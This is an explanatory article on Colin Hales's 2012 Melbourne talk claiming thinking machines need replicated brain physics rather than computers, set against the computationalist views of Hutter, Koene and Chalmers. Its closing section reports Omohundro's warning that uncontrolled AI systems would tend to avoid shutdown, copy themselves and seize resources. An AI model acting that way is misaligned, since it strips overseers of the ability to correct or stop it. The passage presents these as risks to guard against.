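# Colin Hales's talks on artificial general intelligence at the Singularity Summit Australia

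## The Melbourne summits and the record of Hales's talks

Colin Hales is an engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne who studies the brain's electromagnetic fields. He argues that a computer program will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with general-purpose intelligence comparable to a human's. He thinks engineers should instead build hardware in which the brain's own physical processes occur. He presented this view in August 2012 at the Singularity Summit Australia, a weekend conference in Melbourne on the future of technology. Most of the other speakers who discussed machine intelligence there thought of it as a form of computation.

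Hales distinguishes AGI from ordinary artificial intelligence, in which each system solves one specific problem. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess and Watson to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *The modern phlogiston* (2012), a short article for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the general public, Hales called an AGI "a modeller of the unknown". Such a machine must be able to form a model of something that nobody has yet modelled for it, not just perform well on a long list of familiar tasks.

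The Singularity in the conference's name is a hypothetical period of extremely rapid change that would begin after machines exceed human intelligence and help design their successors. The process of machines building ever more intelligent machines is called the intelligence explosion. Writers often say this explosion would cause the Singularity, but the Melbourne organisers used the two terms more or less interchangeably.

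Computationalism, which Hales shortens to COMP, is the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. It is more a framework than a finished theory, since someone can hold it without knowing which computation is the right one. Computationalists claim that the substrate, the physical material of the brain or machine, matters only to the extent that it can run the computation. Hales thinks the substrate matters much more than that, and this is the basis of his disagreement with the other speakers.

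### From electrical engineering to the brain

Hales told Tam Hunt, in the podcast *Can computers ever be conscious?*, that he was originally an electrical engineer and that his interest in the brain began with a passion for machine intelligence. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Colin Hales*, lists an honours degree from Monash University, a master's from Brunel University and a research doctorate from Melbourne, where he is an Honorary Fellow in the Department of Anatomy and Physiology. He can fairly be called an "engineer turned neuroscientist", though even his doctorate was in electrical engineering. Its subject was the origin of the electric and magnetic fields in excitable tissue, whose cells produce electrical impulses.

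*Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, which Hales wrote with Marissa Ericson in 2022, traces those fields to the membranes of neurons and of glia, the brain's other main class of cells. Charged particles gather at and move through the membranes at a scale of nanometres, and each of these sources contributes to a field that fills the whole brain and extends into the space around it. Hales complained to Hunt that most neuroscientists focus on the impulses and leave out the field.

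Hales's work combines engineering and philosophy, as two of his 2011 publications show. One concerns the electric field of a patch of ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross a cell membrane. The other, *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature*, challenges the assumption behind most AGI research. By July of that year he was also designing chips to do physically what brain tissue does. In June 2022, in a post to an AGI mailing list signed Colin, he described the chip he was building at the university as made of artificial neurons, with "no general-purpose computing, no software, no models, no programming".

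By the 2012 summit, Hales had been publishing on both subjects for at least a year and had a machine in mind. He thought AGI was possible and wanted to build one, but he thought almost everyone else who wanted to do so had picked the wrong kind of object.

### Three conferences

Adam Ford organised the Melbourne summits, and the local branch of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, presented them. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human capacities. The summits took their name from an American series. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page *Singularity Summit*, the American event regularly drew more than 800 people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

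The Melbourne summits began on a smaller scale, with a little over a hundred people at the 2010 meeting by the organisers' count. Binh Nguyen, a doctoral student at La Trobe University and one of the speakers, described it in *2010 Australian Singularity Summit Talk* as the first Singularity Summit outside America (Nguyen, 2010). He was writing on Thursday 16 September about the previous weekend, which puts the event on 11 and 12 September.

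In a 2010 abstract, Nguyen proposed to evolve artificial intelligences inside a simulation by giving them increasingly human bodies and making them cope with predators, prey and one another. Another abstract from that year, by the philosopher Russell Blackford, discussed mind uploading, the idea of running a person's mind on a computer. Blackford (2010), in *Singularity Summit AU*, asked whether the result would be the same person or only a duplicate. He told a reader of his blog that he meant neither to advocate uploading nor to debunk it. His question about survival arises only if a computer can house a mind, which Hales disputes.

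The second summit took place at RMIT University on 20 and 21 August 2011, during National Science Week, and had better-known speakers. David Chalmers, the philosopher of consciousness, gave a philosophical analysis of the Singularity. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Steve Omohundro and the physicist Lawrence Krauss were also on the programme. On the Friday before, the organisers held the Australian premiere of *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil.

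The publicity was excited in tone, but the aims it set out left room, at least on paper, for someone like Hales. In the early notice that Josling (2011) forwarded to a mailing list in *Last day for early bird tickets for SIngularity Summit Australia 20-21 August*, the organisers called the Singularity an "event horizon", meaning that nobody can predict the behaviour of beings more capable than themselves, so forecasts stop being reliable at that point. They proposed to discuss how to bring the Singularity about, whether anyone could influence or manage it, and what to do about its risks, and they invited sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

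In the same notices, the organisers forecast when computers would have more powerful "brains" than humans. In June they expected this by around 2030, and in the later announcement, *The Future of Technology* (2011), they allowed 25 years. Both forecasts depend on the idea that brains and computers lie on a single scale of power, so that a computer which keeps getting faster must eventually pass the brain. Hales thinks the brain works by physics that computers lack, so he has no reason to accept that scale or to forecast such a date.

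Ford moved the third summit, held on 18 and 19 August 2012, to the Kaleide Theatre at RMIT and chose the theme "The Profound Future of Technology". That year was the centenary of the birth of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who gave computation its standard mathematical definition. Ford (2012), in *Singularity Summit*, promised a special focus on Turing's work, alongside sessions on artificial intelligence, neuroscience, virtual reality and art. The programme included a panel on Turing as "Visionary and Genius" and a talk by the AI researcher David Dowe on Turing machines. Hales's argument at the summit, that thinking machines do not need computers, fit awkwardly with this focus on Turing.

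Two other events have names similar to that of the conference where Hales gave his phlogiston talk, and are easily confused with it. One is the 2012 Singularity Summit in the American series, which has its own recordings. The other is a more general gathering of futurists, scientists and philosophers that Humanity+ ran in Melbourne and advertised in *H+ Summit @Melbourne* (2011).

### Hales's part in 2012

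Hales was a late addition to the advertised speakers. On 17 July, Wildman (2012) forwarded an invitation, *Adam Ford invited you to "Singularity Summit Australia"*, that lists eight speakers but not Hales. On 6 August, Ford sent out a list that added "Bio Inspired AI Engineer/Researcher Colin Hales" to the same eight.

His talk was titled "The Modern Phlogiston – Why Thinking Machines don't Need Computers". Chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston until Antoine Lavoisier showed in the late 1700s that burning is oxidation. Hales compared the computer's role in AGI research to phlogiston's role in chemistry.

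Hales's talk is listed between two that he is unlikely to have agreed with. The one before it is "Universal AI" by Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University who treats intelligence mathematically. The one after it is "Substrate-Independent Minds" by Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works towards whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The three men then sat on a panel together, "Intelligence and Substrates – Possibilities for the Future". Hales, the speaker most likely to answer no, was not on the second panel, "Is Intelligence Computable?", with Hutter and Koene.

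Hales may have given a second talk, but the evidence favours a single talk with two titles. Ford's later page of speakers links to a 2012 summit talk by Hales under a different title, "20 Years of the Science of Consciousness". The list of talks for the main weekend has only one entry for Hales, and it would probably have included a second talk, since it lists two each for Hutter and Koene.

But the titles describe different subjects, and Hales was writing for the public about both. Besides the phlogiston article, the University of Melbourne lists another media piece by him from 2012, *Learning experience: let's take consciousness in from the cold*. The "20 years" also sounds like his own phrase. The abstract he posted in 2022 opens with "three decades of correlates of phenomenal consciousness", meaning research into which brain activity accompanies experience, and in 2012 it would have been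 two decades. He could easily have had a separate talk on consciousness for the summit or one of the smaller events around it. Based on the list, a single talk seems slightly more probable, and comparing the film with the programme would settle the question.

There is no evidence that Hales spoke at the earlier summits. The 2011 announcement lists eleven speakers, not including him, and ends with "and many more". The organisers did add people late. Omohundro and the roboticist Ray Jarvis are missing from the June list but appear in the later one, and Hales was himself added between July and August the following year. Chalmers's list of his filmed discussions, *conversations, debates, and panels*, includes a 2011 summit panel on artificial general intelligence with Goertzel, Omohundro and the engineer James Newton-Thomas. Hales would have been a natural choice for that panel if he had been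 on the programme, but he was not on it. Blackford and Nguyen both referred their readers to a full programme for the 2010 summit, but no copy has been found. Hales may have been in the audience in either year. His documented appearances are all from 2012 and consist of one talk, one panel and perhaps a second talk.

### The article and the talk

Ford filmed the whole 2012 summit and put most of the videos on his YouTube channel, so a recording of the talk probably survives. No transcript or abstract has been found, and the only known written details are the title, the panel and Ford's half-line description.

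The closest thing to a text of the talk is *The modern phlogiston*, which *The Conversation* published on 25 June 2012, just under eight weeks before the summit. The talk had the same title, apart from punctuation and capitalization. The article came out before Hales was listed as a speaker, so it is not a write-up of the talk, though the talk may have grown out of it. Hales had already made the same complaint about AGI research in July 2011, including a comparison with artificial fire, so he probably argued the same thing at the summit in August 2012.

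The article is therefore a good guide to the thesis and a fair guide to the examples of fire, the Wright brothers and the flight simulator that never leaves Melbourne, but a poor guide to finer details. It runs to fewer than a thousand words, is written for readers who may never have heard of AGI, and covers the brain's physics in a couple of sentences. The summit audience had paid to hear about machine intelligence, and Hutter and Koene were on the same programme, so Hales may well have spent longer there on the neuroscience or on his chip. He wrote the article in June, so its wording should not be quoted as what he said in August.

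Hales's later writings are more detailed, but they could mislead readers about his views in 2012 because he grew more confident. In the article he proposed to build artificial brain tissue and then "learn about how (if) it works", and he expected the first attempts to stumble like the Wright brothers' early flights. In the 2022 post he says the chip is "AGI because it can't be anything else". The 2012 version is easier to defend because it proposes an experiment whose result he did not yet know, while the 2022 post takes the result for granted.

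The panel is the larger gap in the record, because the article has no counterpart to anything Hales, Hutter and Koene said to each other there. Hutter and Koene had thought hard about the opposite view and could press Hales on it, but the article has no named opponent and doesn't contain a reply to any particular objection.

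## Hales's case: a computed model of a brain is not a brain

Hales did not set out his June 2012 article as a formal argument. He told stories about fire and aeroplanes and let readers assemble the reasoning for themselves. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computed model of a natural process does not produce that process, however accurate the model is.
2. People who made artificial versions of natural processes, such as fire and flight, got the real physics going first and worked out the theory later.
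3. General intelligence is a natural process that the physics of the brain produces.
4. AGI researchers everywhere use computers, which run models and leave the brain's physics out.
5. Since the 1950s this approach has produced plenty of good AI and no AGI.
6. So researchers have no good reason to assume that a computer will ever be an AGI, and someone should build the brain's physics and see what it does.

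This conclusion is weaker than "computers cannot think", because Hales calls the expectation of AGI from computers "without precedent in science", and unprecedented things sometimes happen. He mainly wants to shift the burden of proof onto the people who use computers to pursue AGI.

### Phlogiston, fire and flight

Hales compares computing to phlogiston because, in his view, everyone in AGI research assumes it is necessary though nobody has shown that it is. Lavoisier disproved phlogiston by experiment, and Hales wants to use experiments with artificial brain tissue to show that AGI doesn't need computing.

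The comparison with phlogiston is less close than it looks. People who believed in phlogiston could light a fire and were wrong only about why it burned, whereas AGI researchers, as Hales describes them, can't produce general intelligence at all. Lavoisier also had his results when he attacked the old theory, while Hales had only a plan. Hales's argument relies more on the stories about fire and flight.

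In two of them, practice comes before theory. Hales imagines someone in 100,000 BCE who has a fire back at camp and knows that it makes food edible, but doesn't know what fire is. The theory of combustion came much later. The Wright brothers tested shapes in a makeshift wind tunnel, found that some had less drag and more lift, and eventually flew a few feet. Others worked out the detailed physics afterwards. If intelligence is like this, then not knowing how the brain works is no reason to put off building one. In 2019 Berick Cook, a developer on the AGI mailing list, gave Hales that reason for waiting, and Hales answered that neuroscientists had known enough to start since about 2010.

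Hales uses the flight simulator to make a different point. A trainee pilot practises landings and, for fun, stalls a jetliner over a shopping mall. The pilot has simulated flying 16,384 km, roughly the distance from Melbourne to London, but has gone nowhere and killed no shoppers. Hales adds that if a computed model of fire were fire, the computer would burst into flames. He compares AGI researchers to travellers who want to reach London but spend 60 years building one simulator after another, stepping out of each one still in Melbourne.

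A year earlier he had used a cruder analogy on the Everything List, a discussion group for physics and philosophy. In it, an ancient hominid called Gronk paints flames on a rock, hangs meat over them and waits for it to cook. The rock stands for the computer chip and the painted flames for the program. The simulator is the fairer comparison, because a good simulation tracks much of what the real thing does, which a painting of flames doesn't.

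Both images share the weakness that they involve things people want for their physical effects. People want a fire to give heat and a flight to take them somewhere, and a model does neither. But the physics matters much less for some other things people want. Jason Resch, another member of the list, replied to the Gronk story with the example of the telephone, which does away with the direct vibration of air between one person's mouth and the other's ear but still lets them have a conversation. In his article, Hales assumes that thinking is more like a fire than a conversation. Chalmers challenges this assumption directly when he answers simulation arguments by saying that some properties depend only on how a system's causes are organised. Hales tries to supply the missing support for it in his 2011 paper on whether a computer could be a scientist.

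In *Turing Machines*, Weinberg (2011) posted a video of a working Turing machine, a device that computes by reading and writing symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Hales commented that being such a machine would be like being that pile of gear, whatever was on the tape. That August, Resch replied that if computers cannot produce AGI, then either nobody can accurately simulate the physics of the brain, or human intelligence is more than the behaviour the brain produces.

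Hales took neither option. Simulating the brain's physics is "quite possible, just irrelevant", he wrote, because a physics model only predicts how the universe appears to an observer. That is consistent, but it does not answer Resch's best question, which was what difference remains if the model reacts the same way in the same situations and gives the same answers to the same questions. Hales might have said that the model would behave differently, or that it would behave the same but lack something, such as experience. He did not choose between these very different claims in that reply.

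### The charge against AGI research

In the article, Hales accuses AGI researchers of being the only people in the history of science to expect a computed model of a natural thing to be indistinguishable from the thing itself. He says they confuse the map with the territory. He also complains that millions of dollars a year went to AGI on computers, while no money was spent or planned for AGI with actual brain physics.

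The charge fits some researchers better than others. Koene, who spoke after Hales at the summit, hopes that a sufficiently detailed model of a brain will do what the brain did. But much work on machine intelligence, including the chess computer Deep Blue, doesn't model brains at all. In a December 2008 exchange on the AGI list, Hales told Ed Porter that "a model of general intelligence" was a contradiction in terms, since anyone who delivers general intelligence has delivered the real thing. Porter answered that by "human-level AGI" he and presumably many others meant a machine that could understand language, make sense of what it sees, use common sense and solve problems about as well as most people, not an exact functional replica of a brain. Someone with that aim can accept Hales's point about the word "model" and still try to build such a machine by programming a computer.

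### Brain tissue without a program

Hales proposes building brain tissue out of inorganic materials. In the article he describes brain activity as two kinds of signalling that work together. Action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that travel along neurons, are like an old-fashioned telephone exchange, with lines running from place to place. Electromagnetic field coupling, in which neurons influence one another through the electric fields they produce, is more like a mobile phone network. Hales thinks the materials of the ordinary chip industry would be suitable for both, with changes to the architecture, packaging and connections. He would put the result in some kind of body and study how it learns.

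In the 2011 thread, Hales told Resch that real artificial cognition would have action potentials resonating with one large field, and that it would show an EEG, the electrical trace that doctors record from the scalp. In *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he repeats this expectation for a chip of large enough scale. He uses "neuromimetic" for a chip that contains an inorganic version of the brain's signalling physics rather than a model of it. In *Fwd: Neuromorphic Chips*, a member of the Extropy list quoted a passage from Hales's 2022 paper with Ericson that describes chip materials producing fields "structurally identical to those produced by neurons".

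Hales also counts neuromorphic chips as models, although they imitate neurons in hardware, often with analogue circuits in place of a stored program. A neuromorphic circuit is an electrical equivalent of a neuron, so designers can make its voltages rise and fall much as a neuron's do. But quite different physical arrangements can produce the same voltage. A neuron's voltage comes from the same charged particles that create the field, while the chip's comes from transistors that follow the equations of a model. Hales sees the chip's voltage as the model's output, so for him comparing it with a recording from a brain is no different from comparing the numbers that a digital computer prints out.

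People who build such chips describe them in similar terms. Stanford University's *Our Technology* calls this kind of hardware "a physical realization of a neural model". But the division is not neat, because as few as eight transistors can reproduce the way a population of ion channels opens and closes, which the same page attributes to "the common physical forces" at work in both. Hales accepts that the currents in these transistors obey rules similar to those of some currents in the membrane. So a neuromorphic chip keeps a little of the brain's physics. Hales's own chip, which has no living cells, also leaves some of that physics out, but it keeps the field. Experiments would have to show whether the field is the part worth keeping, and researchers have since studied how far such fields affect neurons.

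### Three kinds of scientific work

In June and July 2019 Hales restated the argument on the AGI mailing list, this time as a claim about how science works. He drew a table with three columns. The middle column was for the natural phenomenon; the left was for its replication, in which people make the phenomenon happen artificially; and the right was for the computed model, in which they explore a theory of it.

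In the case of flight, birds are the natural phenomenon. The Wright brothers' wings of wood and canvas are the replication, since they produced real lift without feathers. The model is the equations of airflow, which people once worked through by hand and now give to a computer.

The Higgs boson, a particle that the standard model of particle physics predicted, is a better example of why Hales wants the columns kept apart. Calculating with the standard model could never show that the particle existed. Natural Higgs bosons were too hard to find, so physicists built a machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to make some, and this replication provided the evidence. Hales contrasts this with LIGO, the experiment that detects gravitational waves from space. Its scientists observed the natural phenomenon without replicating it. Replication would have meant firing two black holes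 at each other.

In the row for the brain, Hales finds plenty of models but puts a question mark under replication. He asked members of the list to name one proposal by neuroscientists to build the brain's physics without living tissue, and said he had been looking for one for 20 years. He argued that AGI researchers are doing theoretical neuroscience and mistaking it for building an intelligence.

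He also used the table to propose an experiment in which researchers would build two artificial brains, one that runs a model and one that contains brain physics. They would put both through the same learning tasks in a double-blind comparison, with natural brains as the standard. They could start with a single cell and work up. If the model fell behind, they would learn which piece of physics it lacked. If it kept up, they would have evidence that the material doesn't matter. This position is better than the one he took with Resch because a result could now count against it.

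He also wrote that the brain is "100% computation" but not a computer, a concession that readers of the 2012 article might not expect. He meant that the brain's own physics does the computing, and that nobody has shown a computer's physics to be equivalent.

### Mahoney's objection

Matt Mahoney, a regular opponent on the list, thought the table had one column too many. He pointed out that people developed burners and aeroplanes without any computer simulation, so those examples need only two columns, one for the natural phenomenon and one for its artificial version. For AGI, the two entries would be the brain and the computer. On this view the computer corresponds to the aeroplane, and Hales was wrong to class it as a simulator. Mahoney added that nature's way of getting a result is not the only one. Electric heaters warm people and hot air balloons carry them into the air, though neither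 resembles anything in nature.

Hales replied that the column for models had always been there. Before electronic computers, people did the calculations on paper, and "computer" was a job title, one his Aunt Pat had held. He then talked about the Wright brothers' calculations, their wind tunnel, CERN and LIGO.

This answers the smaller half of the objection. Hales is right that theory and calculation existed before electronic machines, though he conceded that there was no serious numerical work on combustion in Lavoisier's day. He didn't address heaters or balloons, which are the harder cases. An aircraft wing uses the same physics of lift as a bird's wing, but a balloon flies without it, because the air inside is lighter than the air outside. An electric heater produces real heat without combustion. Neither is a simulation. If a computer is to a brain as a balloon is to a bird, then we can't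 tell from its lack of brain physics whether it can be intelligent.

Hales had already given Cook most of a better answer. Cook asked whether the replication would become irrelevant if a computed model matched the brain in function. Hales said that in theory it would, but that such a match "demonstrably never happens". He claimed that AI systems learned about a million times more slowly than people and broke down when they met something new. As a reply to Mahoney, this would mean that the balloon has not left the ground. It's a good reply, but it makes Hales's case depend entirely on what computers can do, so his judgement about the AI of 2019 has to be checked against later AI.

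Hales and Mahoney disagreed partly about aims. A few days earlier, Mahoney had told Hales that AGI is engineering, and that people fund it because they want to automate human labour. Hales wanted to know how a brain produces intelligence, and for that purpose a balloon would be a poor substitute for a bird. But the title of Hales's article refers to thinking machines, and someone who only wants a machine that thinks can agree with Mahoney without making a scientific mistake.

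### How strong the claim is

Hales's confidence has gone up and down over more than 20 years. In August 2002, a post signed with his name and very close to his later views, *RE: Nightline comments on AI* (Hales, 2002), appeared on the Extropians mailing list. It proposed a test that would-be builders of AGI fail if they write one line of code for the machine's final program. A recipe is not a cake, he explained, and most researchers were writing recipes. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky could not follow the reasoning, Hales explained it at more length the next day and added, "In the end I may be wrong." He described a machine that was cellular, parallel and trained rather than programmed, but did not mention electromagnetic fields. He seems to have become convinced that programs were the wrong route before he developed his account of the right physics.

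By 2008 he was asking less of Porter. He wrote that researchers could use models if they had a scientific basis for claiming that those models could deliver general intelligence. In July 2011 he was blunt again, telling the Everything List that general intelligence would come from replication, not computing. In his milder article of June 2012, he argues that computers have failed so far and that nobody has tried the alternative. He expects to learn from his hardware what a model can compute "and what I can't".

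The 2019 posts contain both versions. At the end of June, Hales wrote that real artificial general intelligence lay in the replication column and that the relevant people did not know it. Within a week, under questioning, he insisted, "I never said it's the only way!" His considered position was that researchers must pursue both routes and compare them, and that until they do, nobody knows whether a computer is enough. The 2020 preprint keeps to this position and calls replicating brain physics "a possible but neglected option". Mahoney, unmoved, summed up the preprint as a plan to reproduce the electromagnetic noise of neurons and complained that it had no experimental evidence.

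Hales then became more certain, though no experiment explained the change. In the preprint he looked forward to the first prototype results "over the coming years", and he was still building the chip when he made his confident claim for it in the 2022 post signed Colin. By 2025 he was again saying that AGI on general-purpose computers is unlikely ever to happen. Hales (2025) was posting computed pictures of the field around a single neuron on the social network Bluesky, where his profile gives his mission as inorganic brain technology for machines that handle novelty as natural intelligence does.

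Hales is less alone in proposing electromagnetic fields as a route to AGI than he was in 2012. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025), from the University of Surrey, also proposes them, but it treats the brain as a hybrid computer, part digital and part field, a description Hales has spent years arguing against.

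## The other speakers' case: intelligence is computation

### Hutter's universal AI

Marcus Hutter has a theory of intelligence that leaves brains out altogether. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes actions, gets observations and rewards in return, and doesn't know in advance how its environment works. Its intelligence is a single number:

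Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment. Simple environments have short programs, so they get more weight in the sum.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At each step it considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This would take infinite computing power, so nobody can build AIXI, but real agents can approximate it. By 2011 Hutter and several colleagues had built an approximation that could learn to play tic-tac-toe.

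AIXI is surprisingly close to Hales's modeller of the unknown, since it only models an unknown environment and acts on the model. Hales and Hutter disagree less about what general intelligence is than about how to create it. Hales could fairly say that nobody can build AIXI, so it is no evidence about real computers. Hutter could answer that his formula doesn't include ion channels, so anything that scores well counts as intelligent.

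Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also assumes that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind and body. Hales can grant this for the brain, as he did to Resch. They disagree about functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on their material. Hutter accepts it in his "personal remarks" near the end of the paper, where he also says he is confident that uploading a person would preserve consciousness. He defers to Chalmers on this rather than arguing for it.

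### Faster or more intelligent

Hutter gave a second talk at the summit on whether intelligence can explode. The usual argument that it can starts from computers that double in speed every two years. If AIs take over the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. Hutter expects physics to prevent that, but thinks something that deserves the name Singularity may still happen this century.

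He calls this a speed explosion, and doubts that it is the same as an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated world speeds up, its inhabitants notice only that the world outside has slowed down. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much extra thought helps when the agent has little information. People outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening, and might see only noise.

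Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. The AI researcher Toby Walsh later used a similar point against the Singularity, arguing that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this argument as the "fast thinking dog".

Intelligence may also have a limit, as chess does in perfect play. On Hutter's scale, the limit is AIXI's score. He doubts that humans are near that limit, but says he can't rule it out.

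The summit organisers had forecast powerful machine "brains" by extrapolating computing power. Hutter reports the estimates behind such forecasts, in which the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second and a single computer would match it in 20 to 30 years. But he adds that if AI has advanced mainly through better hardware, and speed isn't intelligence, then AGI may still be a long way off. So Hutter, though a committed computationalist, also had reason to doubt the date. On his theory, the missing part is presumably a better algorithm, whereas Hales thinks it is the physics.

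### Koene's copied brain

Randal Koene starts from the brain and tries to get the mind out of it. His term "substrate-independent mind" comes from an analogy with platform-independent code, which people can compile and run on many different computers, as his organisation Carboncopies explains on its page *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* Whole brain emulation is the route to such a mind that stays closest to current neuroscience. Liu and Writer, in a script for the video channel Rational Animations, divide emulation into three steps: getting the necessary information out of a brain, converting it into a program, and running the program.

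Koene thinks people have underrated the problem of system identification, which means finding out how an unknown component responds to its inputs. A map of the brain's wiring doesn't show this. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objected to an interviewer's reliance on a well-known 2007 report about emulation. He said the report was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with collecting data about the brain's structure. Koene had explained his own approach at Monash University, three days before the 2012 summit. Researchers would decide which signals matter, break the brain into many small identification problems, and solve them with structural scans and recordings of activity.

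Brain emulation works only if the brain can be divided at some level into parts that an emulator can model by their inputs and outputs alone. The Carboncopies Foundation considers the right level an open scientific question. In February 2024 Hales wrote on Bluesky that the brain's field ties the behaviour of whole populations of neurons directly to the cell membrane. If he is right, a model made of neurons joined only by synapses would leave out some of the causes of the neurons' behaviour.

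Koene could respond by adding the field to the model. This might take an impractical amount of computing power, but the result would still be a computation. To rule out emulation altogether, Hales needs to explain why even an accurate computed field wouldn't be enough.

### Chalmers's answer to the flight simulator

David Chalmers had argued years earlier that no such reason exists, in a paper he wrote in 1993 but did not publish in full until 2012, the year of Hales's talk. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) begins with what it takes for a physical object to run a computation. The object's states must correspond to the program's states, and each state must reliably cause the next one the program specifies. This must hold for every state the program allows, including those that never come up on a given run. Very few objects meet these conditions by chance,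 because a system of 1,000 parts with ten possible states each has at least 10^1000 of them to satisfy.

On this account, a running program is a physical system with real causes inside it. Chalmers calls the pattern of those causes, whatever the parts are made of, the system's causal topology. A property is an "organisational invariant" if a system keeps it through every change that preserves this pattern. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal pattern as one in the air. Digestion isn't one either, because metal parts that interact in the same pattern as a stomach's won't break down food.

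But some properties do survive simulation. A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated fire gives no heat. Chalmers replies to arguments like Hales's that a good enough simulation replicates the organisational invariants of the original and only simulates everything else. So we can't use the flight simulator to decide whether a simulation could think until we know whether thinking is an organisational invariant.

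Chalmers groups the mind with sums, and argues separately for what minds do and what they feel. He says learning, belief and perception are defined by their causal roles, so a system with the same pattern of causes will have them too, given the right surroundings. For conscious experience, he supposes that neurons and silicon chips with the same causal topology give rise to different experiences. If a brain's neurons were replaced with chips one at a time, two systems along the way would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. He then imagines both versions of the differing circuit in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would turn a red experience into, say, a blue one, but the system's processing would stay the same, so it could never notice, however often someone flipped the switch. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience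 also depends on the pattern of causes.

The argument about experience is the weaker of the two, because someone who thinks experience can change without affecting thought or behaviour can accept the odd result. The argument about learning and perception is much harder to reject, and it is the one that matters for building a machine that thinks.

Hales could object that if neurons affect one another through electric fields, a chip in the thought experiment that copies only the synaptic signals does not preserve the causal topology. But Chalmers allows one kind of causal link to replace another, provided that the same things still depend on each other in the same way, so a computed field could replace the physical one.

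### What Hales has to deny

In December 2024 Hales complained on Bluesky that if the brain is an exception to his rule about computed models, nobody knows why. Chalmers had argued three decades earlier that thinking is an organisational invariant and that a computer running a model of a brain has the brain's causal topology, which would explain the exception. Calculators are exceptions for the same reason, so the brain isn't unique. To reject this explanation, Hales must deny at least one of Chalmers's two claims.

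If he denies the first, he is saying that two systems can have the same internal pattern of causes and behave alike, though only one of them thinks. No test of behaviour could then detect the difference, including the side-by-side learning experiment he proposed in 2019.

Hales doesn't seem to want this. In his 2025 podcast with Hunt, he predicted that a machine without a first-person perspective would have a permanent "behavioural deficit". That pushes him towards the second denial, because a model that behaves worse than the brain must leave out some of the causes of the brain's behaviour. Either the modellers left out physics they could have included, or nobody can compute the brain's physics. But Hales had told Resch that people could simulate that physics. He can't easily hold both that an exact simulation is possible and that it would behave worse than the brain.

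Hales could reply that the simulation is possible in principle but hopelessly slow in practice. A computer that needs a week to work out one second of a brain's field can't run a robot. This would be a respectable reason to build the physics instead, but it is only an argument about speed. The flight simulator analogy was supposed to show something stronger, because a flight simulator never gets to London however fast it runs.

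Chalmers names three things that would refute his view: uncomputable laws of physics that affect thought, mental abilities that depend on infinitely precise quantities, or a non-physical substance with uncomputable workings. He considers all three unlikely. He does not include electric fields. They vary continuously, but he argues that a digital model can follow a continuous process as closely as anyone likes, and that noise in the brain would swamp the tiny remaining differences.

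Chalmers argues only that some computation is enough for a mind. He does not argue that anyone has written such a program, or that programs unlike a brain will produce a mind. Hales's complaint about 60 years of failed attempts could therefore be justified even if Chalmers is right.

### Two questions about the Singularity

In 2011 Chalmers joined Ben Goertzel, Steve Omohundro and James Newton-Thomas on the summit's panel about progress towards AGI. Their own talks and papers suggest that they had different routes and obstacles in mind. Goertzel led the OpenCog software project and was speaking that weekend on "AI Roadmaps". Omohundro wrote in his talk abstract that fully rational minds need more computing power than today's computers can provide. He expected minds to progress from simple reflexes to learning, deliberation and finally self-improvement as their resources grew. Chalmers had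 listed possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion, including diminishing returns, disasters and deliberate prevention. According to Hutter, both he and Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was disinclination, meaning that people or machines might choose not to go on.

The other speakers shared the goal and the assumption that more and better computing leads towards it. Their remaining questions were when the Singularity would come, what it would be like and how to make it go well. Not all of them were confident about the timing. Goertzel and Omohundro sat on another panel that weekend with the physicist Lawrence Krauss, and Omohundro later posted a video of it, *Melbourne Discussion on the Perils of Prediction* (2012).

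Hales asked whether the machines people were building could lead to a Singularity at all. His 2012 article doesn't discuss the Singularity, but he rejects the route, not the goal, and he told Hunt that the prospect of such machines "gets me out of bed every day". Hutter's main routes to a Singularity are uploading, reasoning software, learning agents, artificial evolution and an awakened Internet, all of which use software. He sets aside drugs and genetic engineering as too limited. Hales's inorganic brain tissue falls outside these usual categories because it is neither software nor an improved human brain.

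### What it would mean for the risks

Australian audiences were also hearing that such machines might be dangerous. *The Future of Technology*, the 2011 summit announcement, quotes the AI researcher Hugo de Garis on "species dominance", his name for the issue of artificial brains far more intelligent than people. In *Singularity Summit Australia Talk*, Omohundro (2011) warned that uncontrolled intelligent systems would tend to protect themselves, avoid shutdown, copy themselves and take over resources. He wanted to proceed in stages, using limited, safe systems to help develop stronger ones. In *Talk at Monash University, Australia*, Omohundro (2011) added that the first systems should come with mathematical guarantees, for instance that they run only on specified hardware and reliably shut down.

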